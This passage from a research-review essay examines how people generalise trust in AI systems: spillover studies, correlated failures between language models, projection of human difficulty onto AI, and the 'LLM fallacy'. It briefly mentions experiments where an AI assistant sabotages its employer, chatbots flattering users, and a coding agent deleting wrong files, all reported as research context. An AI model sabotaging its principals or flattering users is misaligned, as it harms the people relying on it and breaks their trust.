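Lopez and colleagues used voices instead, in a study where 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Some students had one assistant for the whole house, while others had a different assistant in each room, with its own name and voice. After 12 rounds without errors, the living room's automation began to fail 40% of the time, while the other rooms' automation kept working perfectly. The table gives the students' trust in each room's automation,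 from 0 to 100, before the faults began and at the end.

| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, the loss of trust stayed in the living room. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose, and Lopez and colleagues call this system-wide trust because the change reached those rooms. The faulty room seems to have made the others look good by comparison. Neither condition showed a pull-down in the usual sense, where people judge all the systems by the worst one. The experiment is better evidence that people sometimes contrast one machine with another than that separate voices prevent a bad reputation from spreading.

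One device's failure lowered trust in other devices most among people who operated none of them. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* describes a study in which airline passengers learned that the oxygen masks on a plane had failed. In most cases, their trust in the plane's other automated devices dropped nearly as much as their trust in the masks, although the devices were logically independent. Passengers know almost nothing about these devices except that they are on the same plane, so they had little else to judge them by.

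Experienced operators may behave differently. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports on 13 fighter pilots who each flew six missions in a realistic simulator, watching four drones at a time. An unreliable drone did not significantly lower their trust in the others. Giving the drones different names and hinting at different abilities made no difference either, perhaps because the pilots already told them apart. With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in trust, and Joseph Lyons, who led it, warned against relying on it alone. The result does fit a pattern that Lopez and colleagues point out. Three of the few experiments that found component-specific trust ran over several days, while most of the others gave people about an hour with the machines.

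All of these aids belonged to one plane, house or mission. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) asked whether one algorithm's poor performance would also count against unrelated algorithms. According to a summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), participants worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks, and after one did badly they were less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to a loss of confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. A person could lose that confidence without thinking that all algorithms are alike.

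Distrust does not always spread from a person to the AI they work with, however. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician working with an AI assistant. When the technician failed, participants trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. This is what we would expect if people generalise only within a kind, such as from one AI to others. The experiment did not include a second technician, so we don't know whether the distrust would have spread to other people.

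### Whether a good record spreads too

Nearly all of this research is about failures, but studying good performance would help distinguish between the rival explanations. If people think AI systems are alike, an impressive one should raise their opinion of the rest as much as a bad one lowers it. If people simply dislike algorithms and look for reasons to reject them, only failures should change their opinion of other systems.

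Manoli and colleagues did not test the effect of good acts. They cite research finding that a friendly encounter with one member of a human outgroup often improves people's view of the whole group, so a similar effect for AI would not be surprising.

The closest evidence concerns a single AI system that does several jobs. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use what looked like one assistant for checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. Its answers were scripted, which fixed its accuracy on each task. Participants repeatedly estimated this accuracy and decided whether to accept the assistant's answer or rely on themselves.

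Their opinions, good and bad, carried over from one task to the next. People whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. For example, someone whose estimate was 20 points higher than another participant's after the grammar task would begin the travel task about 7 points higher, before seeing any itineraries.

Temperament may explain part of this. A person who is optimistic about AI will tend to give high estimates in every task, which produces the same pattern even if nothing carries over from one task to another. People with a greater general tendency to trust automation did start with higher estimates. Within a task, participants also revised their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. This does not fit well with the idea that one bad experience can ruin an AI's reputation. But Biswas and colleagues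 studied a run of successes and failures in everyday tasks, whereas the benefit stories each described one dramatic failure, and people may respond differently to the two.

The inference here is from one task to another, not from one system to another, as it was for the programmer who gave up using a language model for debugging.

### From opinions to choices

A lower opinion of AI in general matters more if people act on it. In three studies, Longoni and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to apply for a benefit or service they needed if their own state used an algorithm (or a person) to handle claims. On a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely), participants who had read about a failed algorithm averaged 3.15, 3.97 and 4.36, while those who had read about a failed person averaged 2.63, 2.93 and 3.56. The groups differed by about half a point to a point, but they were describing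 what they would do in an imagined situation, and someone who really needs disability benefits would probably apply anyway.

The voice assistant experiment, which measured behaviour directly, gives some reason for caution. The number of voices changed how much the students said they trusted each room's automation, but had no significant effect on how often they used it.

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, had 1,199 participants read about either a human or an algorithm that did badly on a test, for example by failing to spot 16 of 30 college applicants who would never graduate. Participants then recommended whether humans or algorithms should do the job in future, so a single poor result could count against all humans or all algorithms. The stories also varied which of the two was the usual choice, described as having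 done the job for ten years, being used by 85% of the field and being something the system depended on.

| Job and customary choice | Still recommended humans after a human erred | Still recommended algorithms after an algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|
| College admissions, humans customary | 55% | 11% |
| College admissions, algorithms customary | 18% | 19% |
| Testing loudspeakers, humans customary | 48% | 6% |
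| Testing loudspeakers, algorithms customary | 7% | 31% |

When humans customarily did the job, people were far more forgiving of them than of algorithms. When algorithms customarily did it, the difference disappeared in one scenario and reversed in the other. This suggests that some of the harshness towards AI is a dislike of new or unusual things, in which case it should fade as AI becomes ordinary. But Tariq and colleagues also found that people rated an algorithm's errors as more serious than a human's even when using the algorithm was customary, so custom affected people's recommendations more than their view of the error.

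Every version again contained an error, and participants had to choose one of two options. Those who voted for the customary method may therefore have been sensibly reluctant to replace something the whole system depends on, without drawing any conclusion about algorithms in general.

Most of the people in these experiments were Americans recruited online, reading about invented or simplified events. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice tested 392 people in the United States and India, but the oxygen-mask scenario they used was also a story. Manoli and colleagues point out that nobody has checked whether the effect they found lasts for weeks or months. An opinion that drops right after an upsetting story may recover by the next day, particularly if the person then gets a useful answer from another chatbot.

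Their participants were also not especially used to AI. Only 27% in the first experiment and 21% in the second said they used AI or robotic devices at work. A programmer who switches between several language models every day has far more experience to judge from, and in this respect is closer to the fighter pilots than to the airline passengers. That could be one reason Zhou and colleagues saw so few cases of Generalization in their recordings. But nobody in these experiments worked with one real language model and then judged a different one, so we still don't know whether programmers judge all models by one.

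## When generalising from one model to another is a mistake

The experiments on trust and moral spillover measured how far a bad opinion of one AI system spreads to others, but not whether that spread was justified. It is a bias only if people generalise further than the evidence allows, and that depends on how alike the systems are. If language models were as alike as samples of pure tin, it would be reasonable to think badly of them all after one failure.

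### Four inferences under one name

Someone who sees a language model fail can draw conclusions of very different scope, and the word "generalisation" covers all of them.

| From one failure to | Typical conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's other answers to that request | "It will get this wrong again" | The model's answers hardly vary |
| A class of tasks | "It can't debug" | The tasks are about equally hard for the model |
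| The maker's other models | "This company's models can't fix this" | Models from one maker fail on the same tasks |
| All AI | "AI can't fix this" | Models in general fail on the same tasks |

Only conclusions about a maker's models or about all AI generalise from one member of a group to others. The programmer who gave up on using models for any debugging generalised across tasks, and could have done so even if only one language model had ever existed.

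The participant stopped using any model for debugging, so they may have been judging other models too. The recordings could hardly have shown this, because only four of the fourteen programmers used more than one model. Zhou and colleagues describe the Generalization cases as a whole as extending one failure on one problem to "other interactions", without mentioning other models.

Expecting the same model to repeat an answer is usually sound. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compares people's ratings with a language model's in a task using the words "only" and "even". In the trials with "only", the model gave the highest rating every time, even though the researchers had set it to sample with a good deal of randomness. The human ratings varied because people understood the sentences differently.

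### How much one failure tells us about a second model

Suppose that two models each fail 20% of the tasks in some field. With probability *q*, they share the relevant strength or weakness on a task, so they succeed or fail together. Otherwise they fail independently. If the first model fails a task, the chance that the second fails the same task is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2.

This gives 20% when *q* is 0, 60% when it is 0.5 and 100% when it is 1.

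In this example, *q* is also the correlation between the two models' failures, which researchers often report. The share of tasks that both models fail is 0.2*q* + 0.04(1 − *q*). If their failures were independent, that share would be 0.04, so the excess is 0.16*q*. Dividing this excess by the variance of one model's failures, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives *q*.

Users can generalise too much or too little from one model to another, and their error is the difference between their estimate and the formula's figure. If *q* is 0.5, the formula gives a 60% chance that the second model will fail. Someone who is 90% sure it will fail is 30 points too high. Someone who treats another company's model as an independent second opinion will put the chance at 20%, which is 40 points too low.

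The formula applies to a single task. If a user already knows that both models fail 20% of the time, one failure is no reason to expect a higher failure rate on unrelated tasks.

It also assumes that the two models fail equally often. Suppose the older model fails 20% of tasks and the newer one fails only 5%. Even if the older model failed every task that the newer one fails, those tasks would make up only a quarter of the older model's failures. The chance that the newer model fails a task the older one failed is therefore at most 25%, however similar the two are.

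### Estimates of *q*

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often models fail on the same questions, using up to 67 models from 21 makers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each average correlation. These results are approximate because the models do not all fail equally often.

| Models and questions | Correlation of failures | Chance that a second model fails, if each fails 20% |
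|---|---|---|
| The best model, asked again | 0.80 | 84% |
| Six models of similar accuracy | 0.42 | 54% |
| Same maker, mixed questions | 0.53 | 62% |
| Different makers, mixed questions | 0.46 | 57% |
| Same maker, harder questions | 0.40 | 52% |
| Different makers, harder questions | 0.38 | 50% |
| 67 models, competition mathematics | 0.53 | 62% |
| 18 models, competitive programming | 0.27 | 42% |
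| 52 models, graduate science, multiple choice | 0.25 | 40% |

One model's failure is evidence about other models, since it at least doubles the chance of failure in every row. But it is far from conclusive, except when someone asks the same model again. Generalising from one model to all of the same company's models is only slightly safer than generalising to its competitors' models.

These averages can hide large differences between pairs of models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least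 once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 50 overlapped no more than chance would predict.

Many of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. They should have used the smallest circle that contains the points, which is different if the points form an obtuse triangle.

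Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. In 66% of the program pairs they compared, the two programs failed the same tests significantly more often than independent programs would. They also combined five programs by majority vote, which raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

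### From one model to all AI

Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to support a claim about all AI. Three models could each fail half of all tasks, with zero correlation between the results of any two. All three would fail together on a quarter of the tasks if the third failed exactly when the first two had the same result, but on none if it failed exactly when their results differed.

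Chen therefore counted the questions that every model got wrong. We can compare these with the questions that the most accurate model got wrong.

| Test | Best model failed | Every model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 67 models | 54 of 330 | 17 |
| Competitive programming, 18 models | 11 of 63 | 5 |
| Graduate science, multiple choice, 52 models | 20 of 130 | 0 |

Someone who saw the best model fail a mathematics problem and concluded that no AI could solve it would have been right about a third of the time. If the 67 models failed independently, that conclusion would almost never be right, because they would almost never all fail on the same problem. Chen also used the correlations between pairs of models to predict that all of them would fail on 2.1% of the mathematics problems, but the actual figure was 5.2%. No model seems able to solve some of the problems, though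 a few of these may have the wrong answer in the key.

The zero for science is due in large part to the multiple-choice format. When 52 models choose among a few options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Chen asked models 79 of the science questions again without the options, and there were 10 that no model answered correctly.

### Whether newer models are more alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors. Their main measure, which differs from *q*, is how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This happened 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on another, where it would give 13%. Agreement above chance is easy to reach,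 because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. But brand names can be a poor guide to which models are related. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

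Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone, so agreement between good models is not impressive in itself. The correction is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

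If agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong, this is again *q* in the example with two models. Goel and colleagues also count different wrong answers as disagreement and account for each model's confidence. By their measure, models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable.

The programming results suggest the opposite. Nogueira and colleagues scored the overlap in failures so that 0 means independence. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, two of the weaker models, scored 2.40 together, while GPT-OSS, the strongest model in the study, scored only 0.80 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The difference may be due to the kinds of task. A multiple-choice question that two good models both get wrong probably has one very tempting wrong answer, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that nearly all models solved or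 nearly all failed, which removes some of the easiest agreement.

None of these researchers tested how well a model's failure on a task predicts that its successor will fail it too. If the successor is much more accurate, the ceiling calculated earlier applies, and the older model's failures are a poor guide to the successor's, even when the two models have a lot in common.

### How human groups differ

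Language models often share training data and weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model, in a way that members of a human group do not. Developers in different companies train their models on much of the same public text, and one company may build several products on a single underlying model. In one such case, Kim and colleagues found that two models in Meta's Llama family gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. We should therefore expect to learn more about one model from another than we learn about one welfare recipient from another.

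Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a fork, to 102 people and a range of models. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even when the comparison included only one model from each of seven makers. However, the people varied widely in age and background, and a narrower group might have given more similar answers.

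A better-known claim of this kind is weaker because it lacks human data. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported that different models' answers to open-ended requests had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied that answers to the same request are similar partly because they share a topic. Even among pairs of answers expressing different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the 0.8 threshold for high similarity. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained.

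Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Someone who gets that metaphor from one chatbot is right to expect it from the next. But neither study measured how many people would make the same comparison.

The contrast is larger in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. The human figure comes from a 2014 paper that used different questions, and the measure can exaggerate similarity. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so two forecasters who answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because they face the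 same outcomes.

People's failures can also coincide without any shared training data. In a 1986 experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote the missile program independently. Their programs failed together much more often than chance would predict, and follow-up work traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometry. Part of the correlation between models may therefore come from the tasks.

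### Competence and character

All of this concerns what models can do and tend to write, but participants in the sabotage experiments by Manoli and colleagues drew conclusions about the morals of AIs in general.

The formula still applies in principle, with the rate of misconduct in place of 20%. But when misconduct is rare, the result depends almost entirely on *q*. Suppose two assistants would each sabotage their employer in 1% of some set of situations. If one does, the chance that the other would do so in the same situation is 1% when *q* is 0 and about 50% when *q* is 0.5. Nobody seems to have measured *q* for sabotage, so we can't say whether the participants overgeneralised.

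Correlated errors in mathematics or code are weak evidence that two models share a motive, because the models can fail together when a problem is hard or a specification is ambiguous. A shared training method might give them a common motive, and there is some evidence that models from different makers share tendencies as well as weaknesses. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models' ratings of how people express emotions correlated on average at 0.72 with one another and at 0.47 with people's ratings. But a model's answers to questions about feelings may be a poor guide to how it would behave at work.

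Flattery is a better example of a shared behavioural tendency, because every model family in the tests that Batista and Griffiths cite showed it, though to very different degrees. Someone who sees one chatbot flatter can reasonably conclude that others will too, but not that they will do it equally often.

Before suspecting other models of bad intent, a person also has to establish that the first model had it. Readers of the sabotage story were told the assistant's motive, but a programmer whose coding agent deletes the wrong files knows only what happened, and a misunderstood instruction would explain it just as well. If the programmer is wrong about the motive, even a *q* of 1 would not justify suspecting other models of it.

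### When users are right and when they go too far

A user who expects less from other models after one fails is adjusting in the right direction. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring, 20 companies each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, but a jobseeker turned down by one AI system has good reason to expect the same from others.

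People also seem to respond to how alike the systems are. Participants generalised less from one algorithm's failure when Longoni and colleagues told them that states' algorithms differed greatly. This fits the formula, in which a lower *q* justifies less generalisation.

The belief that "no other AI will help me" also has a practical defence, because even if another model could do the job, the user may not know which one. Chen tried four ways of predicting from a question which model would get it right, and none did significantly better than always using the best model. If the user also cannot check the answers, the belief may be close enough to the truth.

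Programmers can often check a model's answer, though, and giving up after one failure can waste their time. Suppose that asking a model and testing its answer takes 5 minutes, and that fixing the bug by hand takes 30. If another model also fails 54% of the time, as in the table for six models of similar accuracy, trying one first takes 5 + 0.54 × 30, or about 21 minutes on average. Asking the same model again, with an 84% chance of failure, takes 5 + 0.84 × 30, or about 30 minutes, which saves nothing. Someone who is 90% sure that another model will fail expects trying it first to take 32 minutes, so they fix the bug by hand and lose about 9 minutes on average.

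The argument that users can reasonably generalise from one model to another also applies only to the task that the first model failed. Correlations between models don't justify expecting failures on other tasks. Tasks that are easy for people may be hard for models, and vice versa, so failure on one task is an unreliable guide to performance on others.

Nobody has compared users' beliefs with the failure rates of the models they use, so it is still unknown whether users typically overgeneralise. Participants in the benefit experiments answered on a seven-point scale, and those ratings cannot be compared with a chance of 54%. They were also rating government algorithms, whose failures may be more or less correlated than those of language models.

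## Misjudging what a model can do and what one did oneself

Users can misjudge a model without comparing it to another, for example by assuming that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI. They can also misjudge their own part in the work and take a good result as proof that they could have managed alone. These two errors are the best candidates so far for biases missing from the general catalogue, because both involve a machine that does skilled work in a human-like way, and few people had used such a machine before ChatGPT. But each also resembles biases that psychologists named long ago.

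One way to test whether an error is new is to check whether the nearest listed bias, together with its known causes, predicts the error's direction, its rough size and what will correct it. If it does, the error is the old bias in another setting. If any of these predictions is clearly wrong, the catalogue is incomplete. The test has to include the known causes because almost any result can be matched to the name of some listed bias.

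Automation bias is one entry that passes this test. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people picked up more bias from a classifier's answers when they knew the source than when the same answers were labeled as human. A skeptic who explained automation bias as only the ordinary tendency to follow advice would have got the size of the effect wrong. Size is the hardest prediction to check because most biases vary a lot from one study to the next, and the check is fair only when an experiment directly compares the old situation with the new one.

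### Human difficulty as a guide to AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for the habit of judging AI by features that matter for people, such as how hard people find a task. In their model, the difficulty that someone expects a task to have for an AI system is

λ*h* + (1 − λ)*a*,

where *h* is the task's difficulty for people, *a* is its actual difficulty for the AI, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. Subtracting *a* leaves an error of λ(*h* − *a*). So people expect too little of AI on tasks that are harder for humans than for AI, and too much on tasks that are easier for humans. If the two difficulties are the same, projection does no harm.

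Projection also affects what people learn from a single result. School tests rest on the idea that pupils differ in ability and questions differ in difficulty. Failing an easy question is strong evidence of low ability, because able pupils rarely do it, while failing a hard question is weak evidence, because most pupils do. A correct answer is stronger evidence of high ability when the question is hard. In the invented example below, someone undecided about whether a test-taker is strong or weak sees one failure.

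| Test-taker and question | Strong ones fail | Weak ones fail | Chance of being weak, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil, easy question | 2% | 20% | 91% |
| Pupil, hard question | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| AI, any question | 10% | 30% | 75% |

Someone who treats the AI as a pupil will be 91% sure that it is weak after it fails an easy question and 60% sure after it fails a hard one, when the right figure is 75% in both cases. This person reasons correctly from the evidence, and their only mistake is to assume that the AI fails questions at the same rates as pupils.

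### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

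The researchers then paid people for accurate predictions. After trying the problems themselves, 222 people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved a given problem, and another 911 estimated the chance that ChatGPT had.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which was almost exactly right, but they overestimated how much its success depended on a problem's difficulty for people. They expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. For each additional percentage point of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their predicted success rate by 0.32 percentage points for ChatGPT and 0.67 for a person. ChatGPT's actual success rate fell by about 0.1 points, with a standard error of about the same size, so it may not have fallen at all.

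The slope for ChatGPT was half the slope for people, which might mean that participants projected only partly. Alternatively, they may have thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than most people, and someone very able finds most school problems fairly easy. Dreyfuss and Raux checked this by looking at only the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Their predictions for people fell by 0.35 points, nearly the same as the predictions for ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because it selects participants by their answers, but it suggests that people pictured ChatGPT as a person good at mathematics.

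In the next part, participants saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their prediction for another. The study estimated that success on one of the hardest problems raised confidence in ChatGPT by about 13 points more than success on one of the easiest, while failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. For human test-takers, the corresponding differences were about 16 and 11 points. A problem's difficulty therefore mattered more to participants when ChatGPT succeeded than when it failed.

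Newer models are much better at mathematics than the AI in this experiment. The error depends on the gap between *h* and *a*, so researchers have to measure its size again for each model and kind of task. The experiment is still good evidence of how people form their expectations.

### Using AI for everything or for nothing

Projection can lead to bad decisions about when to use AI. Suppose AI is better than people at one kind of task and worse at another. The best policy is to use it only for the first kind, but Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully cannot settle on it. If AI does better than people on the hard tasks, this person concludes it has more ability and gives it the easy ones too. If it does worse than people on the easy tasks, they conclude it has less ability and stop using it for the hard ones. People who don't use AI at all can go on avoiding it indefinitely,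 because they see no results that could change their minds.

To test this, they had participants give 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and see each time whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the half that were easy for them and 23% of the half that were hard. The AI solved 66% of both kinds. Participants then chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

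| Choice | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People for easy, AI for hard | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People for both | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for easy, people for hard | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

About half of the 117 participants were introduced to the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The rest were introduced to it as a "black box", described without human terms. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for both kinds of problem and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

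Dreyfuss and Raux chose success rates that made it tempting to use AI for everything, and participants who did so lost only about one correct answer in 20, so the share who did it is not an estimate of how often this happens elsewhere. The evidence that the black box improved decisions is also weaker than the evidence that it reduced over-use. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it reduced over-use but did not lead to more of the best choices, apparently because many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people. For the second, smaller sample, the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". Decisions improved only in this sample, and the improvement was barely statistically significant.

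### The parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey selects from answers that the website's staff have checked. When it selects the wrong one, the user gets a good answer to a different question.

The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of useless answers to the same question. Parents rated the answers in each pair as equally useless, but rated one misunderstanding as much more natural. For example, when users asked which car seat to buy, one answer explained where in the car to install the seat and the other discussed brands of baby food.

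They showed 905 parents and expectant parents three helpful answers followed by two useless ones, which were randomly chosen to be either natural misunderstandings or bizarre. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the bizarre answers than after the natural misunderstandings, and their trust fell 75% further. When offered a link to either Dewey or a list of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen bizarre answers chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen natural misunderstandings. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it, only about 6 and 15 people.

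This is strong evidence that people care how human an error looks, not only how useless the answer is. It is less clear that this is a mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey is highly accurate overall, so a bizarre answer was a poor guide to its quality, but participants didn't know this. Whether their reaction was reasonable depends on whether chatbots that make bizarre mistakes are generally less accurate than chatbots that make natural ones, and nobody has measured that. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, the researchers could compare people's expectations with ChatGPT's results.

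Dreyfuss and Raux also conclude that making AI seem human can backfire, because users then hold its odd errors against it. The field experiment doesn't test this, since Dewey looked equally human to everyone. In the experiment that varied the AI's human features, those features led people to use it too much.

### Whether an older bias predicts projection

The representativeness heuristic, judging probability by resemblance, predicts the direction of the error. An AI that fails an easy sum resembles a person who is bad at mathematics, so people will expect it to fail at other sums. People who rely on the heuristic tend to neglect statistical information such as sample size, as in the hospital problem, which suggests training them in statistics. But that would not help someone who weighs the evidence perfectly and judges the AI by the failure rates of pupils. The heuristic also doesn't explain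 why people compare an AI with a person.

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that are not human, explains the error better. The term usually refers to feelings and intentions, but a small extension would cover the order in which people find tasks hard. Anthropomorphism then predicts the direction of the error for any task whose human difficulty we know. It also gets the size about right, since people's predictions for ChatGPT had nearly the same slope as their predictions for people they thought highly of. It points to a remedy, a less human presentation, which reduced over-use in the experiment. The explanation also fits everyday experience with plainer machines, since hardly anyone expects a pocket calculator to have trouble with long division just because people do.

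However, besides removing human features, the black box lowered participants' expectations of the AI, although the difference in over-use remained when the researchers allowed for this. Human features may also not be the main cause. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people who know little about AI rely on what they know about other people. They give an example involving only people, in which a native speaker takes a foreigner's basic grammar mistakes as a sign of poor education. If ignorance is the main cause, experience with AI should help more than changing how it is presented.

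Even if this explanation is right, the error would still be a form of a known bias. Economists use "projection bias" for the assumption that other people, or one's own future self, share one's present preferences, and Dreyfuss and Raux describe their finding as a new type of it.

The projection of human difficulty therefore probably does not need its own entry in the general catalogue. Anthropomorphism predicts its direction, size and remedy reasonably well, if the term covers abilities as well as feelings. But the research also shows that users tend to adopt AI for everything or for nothing, and it identifies the tasks on which they will expect too much, neither of which anthropomorphism alone would have predicted.

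### The LLM fallacy and its proposed causes

Unlike projection, the LLM fallacy is a mistake about oneself rather than the model. *The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) defines it as misreading output produced with a language model as evidence of one's own independent competence. For example, someone might build a working app with a model's help, be unable to repair or explain it, and still list programming as a skill on their CV.

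The paper distinguishes this from automation bias. The app may work perfectly, and its maker may have been right to trust every line, so the error is only in what the maker concludes about their own ability. "I can build an app" is true if it means with a model's help, but false as a claim about unaided ability, which matters in an exam or when the model can't fix a bug.

Kim, Yu and Yi propose that several features of working with a language model cause the error together:

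- **Fluent output.** The text or code looks like the work of a skilled person, and people take polish as a sign of competence.
- **Little effort.** The model does the reasoning, so users never run into the difficulties that would show them what they can't do.
- **Unclear authorship.** In a long exchange, half-formed requests and finished answers blend together, and people tend to infer who did something from how it turned out.
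- **Hidden steps.** Users can't see how the model reached its answer, so they have little to go on when dividing the credit.

This is plausible, but the paper does not test it. It has no experiment and no measure of anyone's self-assessment. It relies on patterns it describes in programming, hiring and education, and on other people's research on related questions. The paper leaves it to future work to compare how competent people think they are with and without a model's help.

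### Overrating the result is a different error

Some experiments from other teams come close to that comparison but measure different things, and the best-known result is easy to mistake for the LLM fallacy. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT's help. On average, participants thought they had got 16.5 right, but they had got 13.0. The university's announcement of the published version is titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

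The participants' other answers suggest that they mainly overestimated ChatGPT. They guessed that it would have got 17.7 questions right on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. The difference of about four questions is slightly larger than their overestimate of the joint result.

They also estimated how many questions they would have got right without AI, which is the judgment that matters for the LLM fallacy. Their average estimate was 11.64 before the session and 11.61 after it. If they had taken the assisted answers as evidence of their own ability, the estimate should have gone up.

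After the session, they therefore credited ChatGPT with about 4.9 of their correct answers. The actual gain was probably about 3.5, since 3,543 people who answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.45. By this measure, participants gave ChatGPT too much credit, which is the opposite of the LLM fallacy. The evidence is not conclusive, because some participants may have repeated the answer they gave at the start, and nobody tested them without AI.

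Studies of speed also find that people overrate AI. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), 1,237 people predicted that AI would make simple tasks much faster, but the tasks took about as long with it as without. They accurately predicted how long they would take unaided. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) also found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, and found no evidence that using it saved them time or effort. Experienced developers in a 2025 study, cited by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

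The speedup illusion is a fairly strong candidate for a new bias. Participants did not show the same bias when they imagined help from another person, so general optimism about getting help would not have predicted it. But optimism about new technology might have, and that is already on the list as pro-innovation bias.

### Self-assessment with an unaided test

Three experiments from 2026 tested people without AI and also asked how well they thought they had done or would do.

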